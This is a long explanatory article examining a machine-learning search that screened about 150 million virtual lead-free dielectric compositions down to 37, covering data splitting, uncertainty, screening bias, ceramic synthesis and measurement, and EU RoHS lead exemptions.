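Most teams choose the test records at random, which can give badly misleading results when the data come from papers. If temperature is an input and the data are split by row, the points at 140°C and 160°C from one curve may be in the training set while the point at 150°C is in the test set. A model can then predict the 150°C point by interpolation, without any knowledge of chemistry. Statisticians call this data leakage, meaning that information about the test answers has reached the training set.

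Keeping each curve whole prevents the crudest leakage, but closely related samples from the same paper can still be split between the training and test sets. Papers typically report a series, say 0, 1, 2 and 3% of some dopant, all made from the same powders in the same furnace. The average paper in the Seoul data set has about three records. If the team assigned 80% of all records to training at random, and one of a paper's three records landed in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two was in the training set would be 1 − 0.2², or 96%.

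This matters because laboratories differ in ways the records don't capture, such as grain size and the purity of the powders. Suppose these differences shift all of a paper's dielectric constants up or down together by about 400, while samples within a paper scatter by only about 100 around the values their compositions suggest. A flexible model can infer a hidden sample's shift from nearly identical training samples from the same paper, which gives a test error of about 100. For a ceramic from a new laboratory, the shift is unknown, and the error is about √(400² + 100²), or 410.

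Splitting by paper avoids this. All the records from one paper go to the same side of the split, so with 448 papers a team might hide 90 and train on the other 358. Some leakage remains if a group publishes several papers on the same system, or if two groups measured the same composition. A stricter test hides an entire chemical family, such as every ceramic that contains tin, to show whether the descriptors carry over to an element absent from the training data. Errors usually rise as the split gets stricter.

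A random split measures how well a model fills gaps in series that have already been studied. Splitting by paper is closer to predicting the next laboratory's result on a familiar kind of ceramic. Searching for new mixtures of known elements is somewhere between what the paper split and the family split test, so a random-split error would be too optimistic for it. However, splitting by paper or family makes the error estimate less precise. An error estimated from 120 independent records is itself uncertain by about 6%, but if those records come from 45 papers and their errors vary together within each paper, the uncertainty is nearer 10%.

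Readers still have to infer a lot from the niobate study, even though it is a fairly full publication. Yuan and colleagues compared three kinds of neural network, then a Bayesian network that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. They also retrained the best of the first three with the formula their search program had found. The table gives R², the share of the variation in d33 that the model accounts for, and the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical size of the model's errors in picocoulombs per newton (pC/N).

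| Model | R² | RMSE (pC/N) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deep network | 0.83 | 56.33 |
| Wide & Deep network | 0.84 | 54.05 |
| Residual network | 0.86 | 49.65 |
| Residual network retrained with the formula | 0.81 | 57.80 |
| Bayesian network | 0.77 | not given |

The two measures are related by R² = 1 − RMSE² / s², where s is the standard deviation of the measured values. The first four rows all give an s of about 135 pC/N, which is the error a model would make by always guessing the average. The residual network's error is nearly two-thirds lower. Retraining that network with the formula made it less accurate, which is another reason not to infer much physics from the formula.

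It is harder to judge how well the best network would do on ceramics from a new laboratory. According to the article's main text, the networks all used the same method of splitting the data, but the text does not describe it. The team averaged repeated measurements of identical compositions, which prevents exact duplicates from landing in both the training and test sets. But with an average of 4.6 samples per paper, a random split would still leave almost every test sample with a similar one from the same paper in the training set. The choice of descriptors poses a subtler risk, because if a team picks those that correlate best with d33 across all the samples, the test samples have already influenced the model.

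### How sure is the prediction?

A test error is an average over many materials, so it doesn't show which individual predictions are unreliable. Researchers need to know this when searching for materials, and they usually estimate it by training an ensemble, a set of models that differ in some random way. Each model might train on its own sample of the records, drawn with replacement, so that some records repeat and about 37% are missing. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the models' predictions, and the standard deviation measures how much those predictions vary.

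Suppose five models predict the dielectric constant of two ceramics at 150°C:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramic A | 3,300 | 3,450 | 3,380 | 3,520 | 3,350 | 3,400 | 86 |
| Ceramic B | 2,600 | 4,300 | 3,100 | 3,900 | 3,100 | 3,400 | 686 |

The means are equal, but A is much the safer choice for the furnace. *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* builds this preference into the search. Its design formula adds up the mismatch between the predicted and wanted properties, the spread multiplied by a chosen weight, and a penalty for breaking physical rules. The search looks for the composition with the lowest total. A large spread also shows which material or condition to look for next in the literature. For temperature stability, each model in an ensemble should calculate its own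 percentage change between 25°C and the upper limit, and the spread should be calculated from those percentages so that errors that shift a whole curve up or down cancel.

The spread among predictions measures how much they disagree, which can be much smaller than their error. Yuan and colleagues' Bayesian network works like an ensemble. It treats its internal numbers as probability distributions, draws many sets of values from them and compares the resulting predictions. The spread averaged 8.6% of the predicted value, which the team took as a sign of narrow, meaningful confidence intervals. Yet an R² of 0.77, with measured values that have a standard deviation of about 135 pC/N, implies a typical error of around 65 pC/N. A spread of 8.6% is only 26 pC/N for a ceramic with a d33 of 300 pC/N, and 60 pC/N even at 700 pC/N, the top of the range in the data.

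Part of the gap arises because the test error includes fluctuations in the experimental measurements, which the team says its uncertainty does not represent. The spread was still useful for ranking, since samples with larger errors generally had larger spreads. The team proposed treating any prediction with a spread above 15% as potentially unreliable. Using the spread as an error bar requires calibrating it by counting how many hidden measurements fall within one spread of the prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68% should. If only 30% do, the spreads need to be about two and a half times as wide.

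Calibration works only for materials like those in the test set. For less similar materials, the models may agree because they are all wrong in the same way. This is clearest with decision trees. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the material has more than 3% tin, and then returns the average of the training records that gave the same results. If no training record has more than 5% tin, no tree has a test that separates 5% from 20%. Each tree therefore gives the same prediction for both if the other inputs are equal, so the spread of predictions is also the same, even if a ceramic with 20% tin behaves very differently.

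Neural networks do not level off in this way, but networks with the same inputs and the same training data can share a mistake too. If the shared error is c and each of n models adds an independent error of typical size s, the error of their mean is about

√(c² + s² / n)

For ceramic A, the predictions of the five models have a spread of 86. If the models shared an error of 300, their mean would be off by about 302, but the spread would still be 86. Adding more models would reduce only the error that differs between models. The shared error could come from failures missing from the literature, or from a change in crystal structure that no record covers.

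An easy precaution is to measure the distance between a new recipe's descriptors and those of the nearest training records, and to distrust a small spread when that distance is large. Tests that hold out whole chemical families from training can supply the distance cut-off, since they show how quickly the real error outgrows the spread as the distance increases.

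## Screening 150 million compositions down to 37

A trained model is fast enough to evaluate every composition in a very large set. At one millisecond each, 150 million predictions would take about 42 hours on one processor. Such a set is also easy to generate, because varying the proportions of a few ingredients in small steps gives a huge number of combinations.

### Where a number like 150 million comes from

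Ceramicists often describe a mixed perovskite as a blend of end members, simple compounds such as barium titanate and strontium titanate. Suppose a team blends k end members in steps of 1%. Each recipe is then a way of sharing out 100 one-percent portions among k compounds, and the number of ways is

N = (99 + k)! / [100! · (k − 1)!]

Five end members give about 4.6 million recipes and six give about 96.6 million. The step size matters as much as the number of ingredients:

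| Step | Five end members | Six end members | Seven end members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,001 | 3,003 | 8,008 |
| 5% | 10,626 | 53,130 | 230,230 |
| 2% | 316,251 | 3,478,761 | 32,468,436 |
| 1% | 4,598,126 | 96,560,646 | 1,705,904,746 |

These counts are only illustrative. The university's account does not give the Seoul team's elements, the range allowed for each or the step size, and very different searches could produce the same total. For example, blending 14 end members four at a time, with at least 1% of each, would give 157 million recipes. The only clue is that SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 differ by 1 mol% of tin. If both came from the same grid, its step for tin was at most 1 mol%.

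SciTechDaily used "150 Million Materials" in its headline and the accurate term, "virtual compositions", in the article. Nobody had made most of these ceramics, and many probably cannot exist. Even the Starrydata collection of Murata and colleagues covers only about 20,000 real samples. Many of the virtual compositions are also near-duplicates, because a ceramic with 30% of some end member usually behaves much like one with 31%. A grid of 96.6 million compositions may therefore contain only tens of thousands that differ noticeably.

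The 150 million compositions are a small fraction of all possible perovskites. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Formability and Cubic Phase* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites a count of more than 28 million for perovskites with two elements in equal parts on the A sites and two in equal parts on the B sites. That count covers only different choices of elements, and varying their proportions would add more.

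The Seoul search is large relative to its data, though, with about 125,000 compositions per record. *Machine Learning Methodologies Applied to Magnetocaloric Perovskites Discovery* (Castro-Anaya, Marese and colleagues, 2025) used 1,227 literature records, almost the same number as the Seoul team, to screen over 1.2 million compositions for materials that heat up or cool down in a changing magnetic field, or about a thousand per record. A finer step between compositions would raise the ratio without taking the model any further from its data, but extra elements or wider ranges would take it into chemistry that the records barely cover.

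### The filters

The university reports how many recipes the search started and ended with, but not the filters, their thresholds or how many recipes passed each one. A search for a stable, lead-free dielectric would normally need the six checks below. If each check is a fixed yes or no, their order affects the computing time and the intermediate counts but not the final list, so quick checks usually go first.

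Checking charge balance takes only arithmetic. If a team blends end members that are each neutral, every recipe balances and the check removes nothing, but it removes many recipes if the team mixes individual elements. For example, mixing barium (2+), sodium (1+) and bismuth (3+) on the A sites in 1% steps, with titanium on all the B sites, gives 5,151 mixtures. Only the 51 with equal amounts of sodium and bismuth balance.

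**Structural stability.** The recipe has to form a single perovskite crystal instead of separating into several compounds. In *Experimental search for high-temperature ferroelectric perovskites guided by two-step machine learning*, Balachandran, Kowalski and colleagues (2018) searched for high Curie temperatures among about 61,500 blends of lead titanate with bismuth-based compounds, of which experimenters had studied only 167. One model first screened for recipes that would form perovskites, and another then used property predictions to pick out promising ones to make.

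A team could keep every recipe with a predicted dielectric constant above a fixed cutoff, such as 3,000 at 25°C, but a recipe predicted to reach 2,990 would then fail however stable its constant is. The alternative is to keep each recipe that no other recipe beats on both the size and the stability of the constant.

**Predicted flatness.** The natural threshold is the industry's own 15% limit, applied up to the highest temperature of the chosen class.

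**Agreement among models.** A team can subtract, for example, twice the ensemble spread from a recipe's predicted dielectric constant and require the recipe to pass with the lower value. This check also guards against an error in the flatness filter. Suppose three models each predict a sharp peak of 5,000 on a background of 2,000, but place it at 50°C, 80°C and 110°C. Their average is 3,000 at all three temperatures. The averaged curve looks much flatter than any single model's curve because the models place the peak at different temperatures.

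The easiest way to exclude lead is to leave it out of the list of ingredients. The Seoul team probably did this, since a caption in the university's account describes the search space as one of lead-free dielectrics.

### How to build a stability filter

The oldest stability filter is the Goldschmidt tolerance factor. Zhao and Wang give 0.75 to 1.05 as the range in which perovskites generally form, and note that some compounds well inside it do not form one. The upper limit is also awkward for anyone working on capacitors, because barium titanate, at about 1.06, would fail. A newer formula also uses the charge nA of the A ion:

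τ = rO / rB − nA · [nA − (rA / rB) / ln(rA / rB)]

Compounds with τ below 4.18 are likely to be perovskites. With the same radii as before, barium titanate has a τ of about 3.75, well below this threshold.

Zhao and Wang trained models to do better than these formulas. They collected 1,502 compounds from the literature, of which 1,078 were perovskites and 424 were not. They counted a sample as a failure if it contained a second compound alongside the perovskite, which is a sensible rule for capacitors too. They described each compound with 456 numbers, which were the average, range, maximum and minimum of 38 elemental properties, calculated for the A site, the B site and the whole composition. They set aside a fifth of the compounds for testing and ran a program on the rest to select the most useful descriptors. Averages of the atomic and ionic radii mattered most, so the models relied partly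 on the same reasoning as the tolerance factor.

The researchers compared seven algorithms, and the three best all combine many decision trees. The most accurate, XGBoost, classified 91% of the test compounds correctly. The published figures imply that it wrongly rejected 14 of 216 perovskites and accepted 13 of 85 non-perovskites, or 15%. In a search, the first kind of error would miss a few candidates, while the second would lead people to fire compounds that aren't perovskites.

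Among the test compounds that XGBoost passed, 94% were perovskites. That figure is high partly because 72% of all the test compounds were perovskites. If only 100 of 1,000 virtual recipes could form a perovskite, XGBoost would, at the same error rates, pass about 94 of those 100 and 138 of the other 900, so only 40% of the recipes it passed could form one.

The team then generated virtual compositions from seven A-site ions and 14 B-site ions, in steps of 10%, with two ions on the A site and up to four on the B site. They allowed tolerance factors from 0.75 to 1.10. They also allowed some charge imbalance, because a perovskite can compensate for missing positive charge by losing oxygen. In BaCo₀.₁Ti₀.₉O₃, for example, if the cobalt is 3+, the positive charges add up to 5.9 instead of 6, and the crystal loses 0.05 of the three oxygens in each formula unit to balance them. Zhao and Wang accepted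 losses of up to 0.5, or one oxygen in six. That limit would be far too lenient for a capacitor, where oxygen vacancies can move and carry current.

These rules left 710,269 recipes. A recipe passed only if all three models agreed, and 505,698 (71%) passed. Even a careful stability filter may therefore remove less than a third of a set that simple rules have already trimmed. Other filters would then account for nearly all of the reduction from 150 million to 37, unless the Seoul team's starting set contained a much larger share of unstable recipes.

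Requiring three models to agree is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the models were trained on the same data and probably share many mistakes. On the test compounds, each model wrongly passed between 15% and 19% of the non-perovskites. If their mistakes were independent, all three would pass a non-perovskite only about 0.5% of the time, but the actual rate is probably higher.

A separate set of models predicted which recipes would be cubic, which allows a rough consistency check, since a cubic perovskite has to be a perovskite. Of the 217,596 recipes that all three models classified as cubic, about 28,000 failed the formability filter. Zhao and Wang attribute this mismatch to the difference between the two tasks, but it also means that at least one of the models is wrong about many of those recipes.

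Filters like these don't show how to make a material. *Material Discovery Bench*, a test by the company Discovered Materials, measures how well language models find new heat-conducting dielectrics for computer chips. All seven models tested found materials that passed the computed checks, averaging between 1.3 and 4.0 per run. Only one of those materials, found by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible synthesis route.

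### Why extreme selection favours overestimates

The Seoul search kept 37 of 150 million compositions, or about one in four million. At that ratio, even very rare screening errors matter. If a bad composition had a one-in-a-million chance of passing all the filters, about 150 would pass, four times as many as the search kept. For at most half of the 37 to be bad, that chance would have to be about one in eight million or lower.

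1,202 records are too few to demonstrate an error rate that low. If a team tested its filters on 240 bad recipes and none passed, the true pass rate could still easily be as high as 1%. The filters may well perform far better, since most bad recipes are nowhere near the thresholds and have almost no chance of passing. The bad recipes most likely to pass are those just below a threshold and those the model misjudges badly.

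Selection also distorts the predicted values of the recipes that pass. A recipe can get a very high prediction because the material is very good, because the model's error happens to be large and positive, or through some of both. The harder the selection, the more it favours recipes with helpful errors. Suppose the true dielectric constants of the virtual recipes follow a bell curve with a mean of 1,500 and a standard deviation σ of 800, and each prediction is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation s of 400. For a recipe with a prediction p, the true value is on average

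1,500 + (p − 1,500) · σ² / (σ² + s²)

Here the fraction is 0.8, so on average a fifth of the amount by which a prediction exceeds the mean is error. The table shows how this grows for a recipe that barely passes the screening threshold.

| Share of recipes kept | Predicted constant at the cutoff | Average true constant there | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2,650 | 2,420 | 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,260 | 3,710 | 550 |
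| 1 in 4 million | 6,000 | 5,100 | 900 |

The model's typical error is 400 in every row. But when only one composition in four million is selected, the model overestimates the selected compositions by more than 800 on average.

The actual overestimate in the Seoul search could be smaller, for two reasons. First, training on squared errors pulls predictions towards the average when the inputs contain little information. This cancels much of the overestimate for recipes similar to the training records, but little of it for unfamiliar ones. Second, only filters that can make mistakes contribute to the overestimate. If exact charge arithmetic had removed 99% of the 150 million compositions, the fallible filters would have kept 37 of 1.5 million, about one in 40,000, and the overestimate in this example would fall to about 730. Counts for each filter would show how much of the selection relied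 on predictions.

In the same way, a search that keeps the flattest predicted curves will favour recipes for which the model has missed a peak.

False positives also tend to come in groups. If the model overrates a recipe with 30% of some end member, it will probably overrate those with 29% and 31% too. The list of 37 might therefore consist of just three or four distinct recipes and their close variants, in which case a single mistake could spoil a large part of it.

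### The 37 candidates and the two that the team made

Other searches have ended with lists of similar length. Jain (2026), in *Machine Learning Narrows Half a Million Perovskites to 38 Solar Candidates*, describes a search for oxide perovskites with band gaps (the energy needed to free an electron) suited to solar cells. Science News' *Artificial intelligence helped scientists create a new type of battery* covers a search that cut 32 million candidates to 23 in 80 hours. The Seoul search started with about 300 times as many candidates as the solar cell search but ended with 37, almost the same number. Researchers can tighten a threshold until the list is short enough to follow up, so its length may reflect their time and budget more than the number of good materials.

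The Seoul team made two of its 37 candidates, and the university doesn't explain why the team chose them. It could have picked the two with the best predictions, the two on which its models agreed most closely, or two that were easy to make from powders it already had. The reason affects what the results imply for the other 35. The top-ranked recipes are the most likely to be overestimated, so success with those would be encouraging for the rest. Success with the two on which the models agreed most closely would be much weaker evidence about recipes on which they disagreed.

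SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 are also very similar to each other. Making both helps ceramicists see how a little more tin changes the properties, but the pair is closer to one test of the list than two, because the model's errors for such similar recipes are probably almost the same.

The university has released no formulas, predicted values or measurements for the other 35, and has not said whether the team tried to make any of them. Zhao and Wang mention an earlier search with a larger test, in which Zhai and colleagues made 11 new perovskites for producing hydrogen with solar heat, and seven showed potential. Because the count includes the four that did not, it gives a success rate.

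## Making the two ceramics and measuring them

The university identifies the two ceramics only by name and tin content. *AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials* does not include their formulas or that of SNBT, the tin-free reference, and the formulas can't be inferred from the abbreviations, which are ambiguous. Ceramicists write BT for barium titanate and NBT for sodium bismuth titanate, so SNBT could be NBT with one more element or BT with two. The S might mean strontium or samarium. These ceramics would have different firing temperatures and different amounts of disorder before tin was added.

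### From powder to disc

The team's firing temperatures and times are also unreported. Most laboratories make mixed perovskites by solid-state reaction, in which powders combine in a furnace without melting. *Accelerated Search for BaTiO3‐Based Ceramics with Large Energy Storage at Low Fields* describes a typical procedure for barium titanate with calcium and strontium on some of the barium sites and zirconium, tin and hafnium on some of the titanium sites. The Seoul team's conditions may have been quite different.

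The researchers started from carbonates of barium, calcium and strontium, oxides of titanium, tin and hafnium, and barium zirconate. Small weighing errors matter because the batches contain so little of the minor ingredients. A 20 g batch of barium titanate with tin on 1% of the titanium sites needs 16.87 g of barium carbonate and 6.76 g of titanium dioxide, but only 0.129 g of tin dioxide. A 10 mg error in weighing the tin dioxide changes the tin content by about 8%. Impurities can also shift the composition. The titanium dioxide in the documented procedure was 99.6% pure, and if the other 0.4% were moisture, titanium would be missing from 0.4% of its sites, a shortfall two-fifths as large as the intended amount of tin.

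Milling, usually with hard ceramic balls in alcohol, then mixes the powders and breaks up clumps. If all the grains in the 20 g batch were the same size, only about one in 300 would be tin dioxide. Neighbouring tin dioxide grains would be six or seven grain widths apart, and the tin would have to spread through the grains between them. The time this takes grows with the square of the distance, so a powder ten times coarser needs a hundred times as long in the furnace.

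The first firing, calcination, forms the compound:

BaCO₃ + TiO₂ → BaTiO₃ + CO₂

In the documented procedure, calcination lasted three hours at 1,350°C. The 20 g batch gives off 3.8 g of carbon dioxide during this step. If the gas escaped during the final firing instead, it could leave pores and cracks. Laboratories usually mill the powder again after calcination, because it cakes in the furnace, and then press it into discs with a little binder.

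A freshly pressed disc is nearly half air. During sintering, atoms migrate to the points where grains touch, and the pores shrink. A disc that goes from 58% to 96% of its full density loses about 15% of its diameter. The documented procedure used three hours at 1,450°C in air, but *Compositionally Graded Multilayer Ceramic Capacitors* describes another tin-containing ceramic, 97.5% of it tin-substituted barium titanate, that needed two hours at 1,300°C. Because temperatures vary this much between similar materials, a guess at the Seoul team's temperature would be unreliable.

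The researchers fired all their compositions on the same schedule, at 1,450°C, to limit the effect of processing on the results. With a single schedule, however, some compositions will be further than others from their best firing temperature. After sintering, the researchers polished the faces of each disc until they were parallel and coated them with silver electrodes, which made the disc a capacitor with one thick layer.

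### Checking the crystal with X-rays

X-ray diffraction tests whether the furnace produced a single perovskite. Planes of atoms a distance d apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at the angle θ given by Bragg's law,

λ = 2d · sin θ

Each crystal structure has its own pattern of peaks, so an unwanted compound adds peaks to the perovskite's pattern. Researchers plot these patterns against 2θ, the angle between the incoming and reflected beams.

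The pattern also gives the shape of the unit cell. With the usual copper X-ray source (λ = 1.54 Å), a cubic perovskite with an edge of 4.00 Å has a peak at 45.3°, from planes half an edge apart. Room-temperature barium titanate is tetragonal, with two edges of about 3.99 Å and one of 4.04 Å, so the peak splits into one at 44.9° and another at 45.4°. *Compositionally Graded Multilayer Ceramic Capacitors* reports how this split changes as tin replaces 1% to 8% of the titanium. The researchers crushed sintered pellets and found only perovskite in the powder. The cell was still tetragonal with up to 3% tin. At 5% and above, the two peaks merged into one broad peak, and the average cell was cubic. Diffraction adds up the signal from a great many cells, so a crystal can look cubic overall even when its titanium ions sit off-centre in different directions.

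Diffraction is less reliable for showing whether 1% of tin has entered the perovskite. Routine scans often miss a compound that makes up less than about 1% of the sample by weight. If none of the tin in the 20 g example entered the perovskite, the leftover tin dioxide would be 0.65% of the weight, so a scan could still miss it.

A better sign is a slight growth of the unit cell. The cell edge of barium stannate, in which tin fills all the titanium sites, is about 0.1 Å longer than barium titanate's. One per cent of tin should therefore lengthen the edge by roughly 0.001 Å and move the 45° peak by about 0.01°, which is less than the shift of around 0.05° caused by mounting the sample 0.1 mm too high. To detect such a small expansion, researchers mix in a reference powder with known peak positions. Mapping the elements with an electron microscope can also help by showing whether the tin is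 evenly spread or gathered in specks.

The university's account contains no diffraction pattern, microscope image or chemical analysis. It does not report whether the Seoul team's discs were single-phase or how dense they were.

### Measuring the constant and the loss

To measure a disc, researchers put it in a temperature-controlled chamber and connect its electrodes to an LCR meter, which applies a small alternating voltage and records the size and timing of the current. The size gives the capacitance, and the flat-plate formula then gives the dielectric constant. For example, a disc 10 mm across and 1 mm thick with a capacitance of 2.38 nanofarads has a dielectric constant of about 3,422. Researchers calculate the loss from the timing of the current. A tan δ of 0.02 reduces the current's lead over the voltage from 90° to 88.9°, so the meter has to resolve about a degree to detect the loss,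 which is one reason loss values are less certain than capacitances.

The loss also depends strongly on the frequency if the ceramic leaks. Leakage adds

σ / (2π · f · ε₀ · εr)

to tan δ, where σ is the ceramic's conductivity and f is the frequency. With a dielectric constant of 3,422 and a conductivity of 10⁻⁶ siemens per metre, leakage adds 0.005 at 1 kHz and 0.05 at 100 Hz. The same hot disc could look excellent at one setting and poor at the other.

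The temperature has to change slowly enough for the disc to stay close to the temperature of the sensor beside it. At 2 degrees per minute, a run from −55°C to 150°C takes about 100 minutes. If the disc lags 3 degrees behind, its peak appears 3 degrees too high on heating and 3 degrees too low on cooling, so measuring in both directions exposes the error. Even without a lag, barium titanate's abrupt transition occurs a few degrees lower on cooling. The robotic system in *Accelerated discovery of perovskite solid solutions through automated materials synthesis and characterization* moves pressed pellets into a furnace with an arm for rapid sintering, then takes a 20-minute dielectric measurement of each one, only as it cools. The researchers tested the system on well-studied materials, including tin-substituted barium titanate, so they could compare the results with published values.

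The university shows measured curves for SNBTS1 and SNBTS2, with the loss plotted underneath. Its text and captions do not give the measuring frequency, any loss value, the temperature range or the direction of the sweep.

### The reported constants and the 15% band

A secondary summary of the *Nature Communications* paper puts the room-temperature dielectric constants at 3,422 for SNBTS1 and 3,307 for SNBTS2. The university's account says only that both are high, so these two numbers still need checking against the paper. If they are right and refer to 25°C, the limits for any of the industry classes that allow a 15% change are:

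| Ceramic | Constant at 25°C | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNBTS1 | 3,422 | 2,909 | 3,935 |
| SNBTS2 | 3,307 | 2,811 | 3,803 |

To meet the X7R limits, SNBTS1's dielectric constant would have to stay between 2,909 and 3,935 from −55°C to 125°C. For X8R, which extends the range to 150°C, *Structure and Dielectric Behavior of Yb2O3-MgO Co-Doped 0.92BaTiO3-0.08(Na0.5Bi0.5)TiO3 Ferroelectric Relaxor* uses a reference temperature of 20°C instead of 25°C. If a ceramic's constant changes by 0.1% per degree near room temperature, the 5°C difference moves the limits by 0.5%, or less than 20 for SNBTS1. That would matter only for a ceramic that barely passes or fails.

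The classes that the two ceramics meet have not been reported. The university says that their constants stay "relatively stable" where barium titanate's changes sharply, so the comparison must extend to about 125°C. But a ceramic can be far steadier than barium titanate and still fail to meet a class. *Structure and Dielectric Behavior of Yb2O3-MgO Co-Doped 0.92BaTiO3-0.08(Na0.5Bi0.5)TiO3 Ferroelectric Relaxor* reports that barium titanate's constant peaks at about 10,000 near 120°C. If another material's constant rose from 3,422 at room temperature to 4,500 at the same temperature as that peak, its curve would look almost flat beside barium titanate's on a graph, but it would be 565 over the limit.

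The cold end is just as important, and the university's description concentrates on heat. For a fully developed relaxor (γ = 2), the modified Curie–Weiss law takes the form

εr = εm / [1 + (T − Tm)² / W²]

where εm and Tm are again the height and temperature of the peak, and W is the number of degrees on either side at which the constant has halved. The easiest place for the peak is 35°C, the middle of the X7R range, and W must then be at least 213 degrees. If the peak is at 80°C, the curve is higher at 125°C but has further to fall on the way to −55°C, and W must be at least 288 degrees. Shifting a peak upward to improve the hot side can therefore cost a material its class at the cold end.

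Going by the numbers in the summary, the constant was also 3.4% lower with 2% tin than with 1%. That difference is too small to attribute to tin without more samples. An error of 0.1 mm in the diameter of a 10 mm electrode changes the calculated constant by 2%, and an error of 0.01 mm in a 1 mm thickness changes it by 1%. Together, these errors give an uncertainty of about 2.2% for each disc and 3.2% for the difference between two. Pores could also explain the gap, since 3% more porosity lowers the constant by about 4%. Measuring several discs of each composition, along with their densities, would show whether the difference is real.

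SNBT's values would be even more useful. The university's comparison chart marks SNBT with a star, but the account does not give the star's coordinates. It also does not report SNBT's room-temperature dielectric constant, loss or temperature curve, or the size of any improvement from tin.

### Predicted and measured curves

For each of the two ceramics, the university plots the model's prediction as a dashed line alongside the measurements. It writes in the caption that the predictions "closely reproduced the trends observed experimentally", but does not report the size of the errors. Matching the trends is a weaker claim than matching the values, because a prediction that is 10% too high at every temperature still has the right trend.

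Close agreement is also easier to achieve for a flat curve than for a steep one. If a material meets the X7R limits, a horizontal line drawn at its 25°C value is accurate to within 15% across the whole temperature range, even though it ignores the effect of temperature. The Seoul model's errors for SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 would have to be well below those of the best horizontal line to show that it had learned more than this. A correct prediction for a ceramic with a pronounced peak would be more impressive, because a horizontal line fits such a curve badly.

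Selecting a few dozen recipes from 150 million favours those whose predicted values are too high, so the dashed lines should tend to lie above the measured ones. If they don't, either the team's filters compensated for this effect or the two recipes it chose were never near the top of the list. It would help to know whether the team plotted the predictions it had before firing the discs or recalculated them afterwards with an updated model.

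Some of the mismatch will come from how the ceramics were made and measured rather than from their composition. *Electrocaloric Effect on Lead-Free Ferroelectrics*, a survey of materials that change temperature when a voltage is applied, finds that published values differ substantially even for nominally similar barium titanate ceramics. It attributes the scatter partly to grain size, porosity and electrodes, and above all to how each laboratory took its measurements.

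*Fusing Direct and Indirect Measurements Through Multi‐Fidelity Learning For Accelerated Electrocaloric Materials* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead a model. The team had 1,421 direct readings of the temperature change in barium titanate ceramics and 4,721 indirect values that other researchers had calculated from the polarization. In a representative test, a model trained only on the indirect values predicted the direct ones with an R² of −2.12, much worse than guessing the average every time. Pooling the two kinds of data gave an R² of 0.05, and using the direct readings alone gave 0.66. Explicitly modelling the difference between the two kinds raised it to 0.90.

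Dielectric constants are simpler to measure, and laboratories probably disagree much less about them. But a model trained on 448 papers predicts roughly the value for a typical published disc, while the team in Seoul measured its own disc, so an offset of several per cent between prediction and measurement would be unsurprising. An error in the shape of the curve would be more serious, because the temperature class depends on it.

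### What the tin might do

The university's account does not explain why the team added tin, but the usual explanation is based on the ion's size and charge. A tin ion has the same 4+ charge as a titanium ion, so it can replace one without upsetting the charge balance, but it is larger. It pushes the surrounding oxygen ions outward, which expands the lattice and strains the neighbouring cells. Like zirconium, it also interrupts the rows of off-centre titanium ions. Because the tin ions are randomly positioned, both effects vary from place to place, and this disorder should broaden the dielectric peak.

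The expansion and the interruption partly oppose each other. Squeezing barium titanate lowers its Curie temperature, so stretching the lattice should raise it. But tin lowers the Curie temperature by roughly 8 degrees for each per cent of titanium it replaces, so the interruption must outweigh the expansion, at least in barium titanate. A larger unit cell in a diffraction pattern would confirm that tin had entered the crystal, but not that the expansion caused the stability.

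Adding 1% or 2% tin also probably could not flatten the curve by itself. In *Compositionally Graded Multilayer Ceramic Capacitors*, the tetragonal distortion persisted up to 3% tin, so those small amounts left the long-range order largely in place. If SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 are relaxors, most of their disorder probably comes from the other elements in SNBT, with tin adjusting it.

The best ceramic that Wang and colleagues found is a useful comparison because it also contains 1% tin:

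(Ba₀.₉₃Ca₀.₀₆Sr₀.₀₁)(Ti₀.₇₅Zr₀.₁₉Sn₀.₀₁Hf₀.₀₅)O₃

Its electrocaloric response stays above 80% of its maximum over a 75-degree range. The team attributes this to a suppressed, diffuse transition and a "relaxor‐like or weakly ordered state". But zirconium and hafnium together replace 24% of the titanium in this material, so its broad response is little evidence that 1% tin has a strong effect.

A change of that size could still matter. A polar region 3 nanometres across contains about 220 unit cells. If tin replaces titanium at random, each region would contain on average about two tin ions in SNBTS1 and four in SNBTS2. That is enough to influence nearly every region, even though only about 6% of the titanium ions in SNBTS1 would have a tin ion as an immediate neighbour.

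Several measurements could test this explanation. A peak that moves to higher temperatures at higher frequencies would indicate a relaxor, as would a slim loop in a plot of polarization against a strong alternating field. X-ray absorption at tin's characteristic energy gives the distances from the tin to the nearest oxygens, and so can show whether the tin occupies the titanium site. Each test would have to include SNBT made from the same powders and fired in the same furnace, because any feature that all three ceramics share cannot be due to the tin.

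## Whether the ceramics could replace what capacitors use now

Most high-capacitance MLCCs already use barium titanate, which contains no lead, so using SNBTS1 in a phone's capacitors would not remove any lead. Most of the lead in electronic ceramics is in piezoelectric devices, such as ultrasound probes and parking sensors. These devices usually contain lead zirconate titanate, which is nearly two-thirds lead by weight. Some high-voltage capacitors also use lead-containing perovskites.

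### Lead and the European exemptions

The European Union's Restriction of Hazardous Substances (RoHS) Directive limits lead to 0.1% by weight of any homogeneous material, a limit the European Commission restates in a 2025 amendment. It therefore applies to the ceramic, not to the whole chip. Barium titanate would reach this limit with lead on about one in 900 of its barium sites.

Exemptions cover uses for which industry has no adequate substitute, and the amendment rewrote those for glass and ceramics. The new provisions have applied since 1 July 2026, according to Conformance's *RoHS lead exemption changes* (2026). The European Commission's *Annex to Commission Delegated Directive amending Directive 2011/65/EU* (2025) gives the official wording. Entry 7(c)-I allows lead "in a glass or ceramic other than dielectric ceramic in capacitors", for example in piezoelectric devices. Entry 7(c)-II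 covers "Lead in dielectric ceramic in capacitors" above a voltage threshold. CIRS's *EU RoHS Directive Update* gives the threshold and the expiry date, and APA Engineering lists the same expiry date for two new entries.

| Entry | Permitted lead | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 7(c)-I | Glass and ceramics other than capacitor dielectrics | 30 June 2027 |
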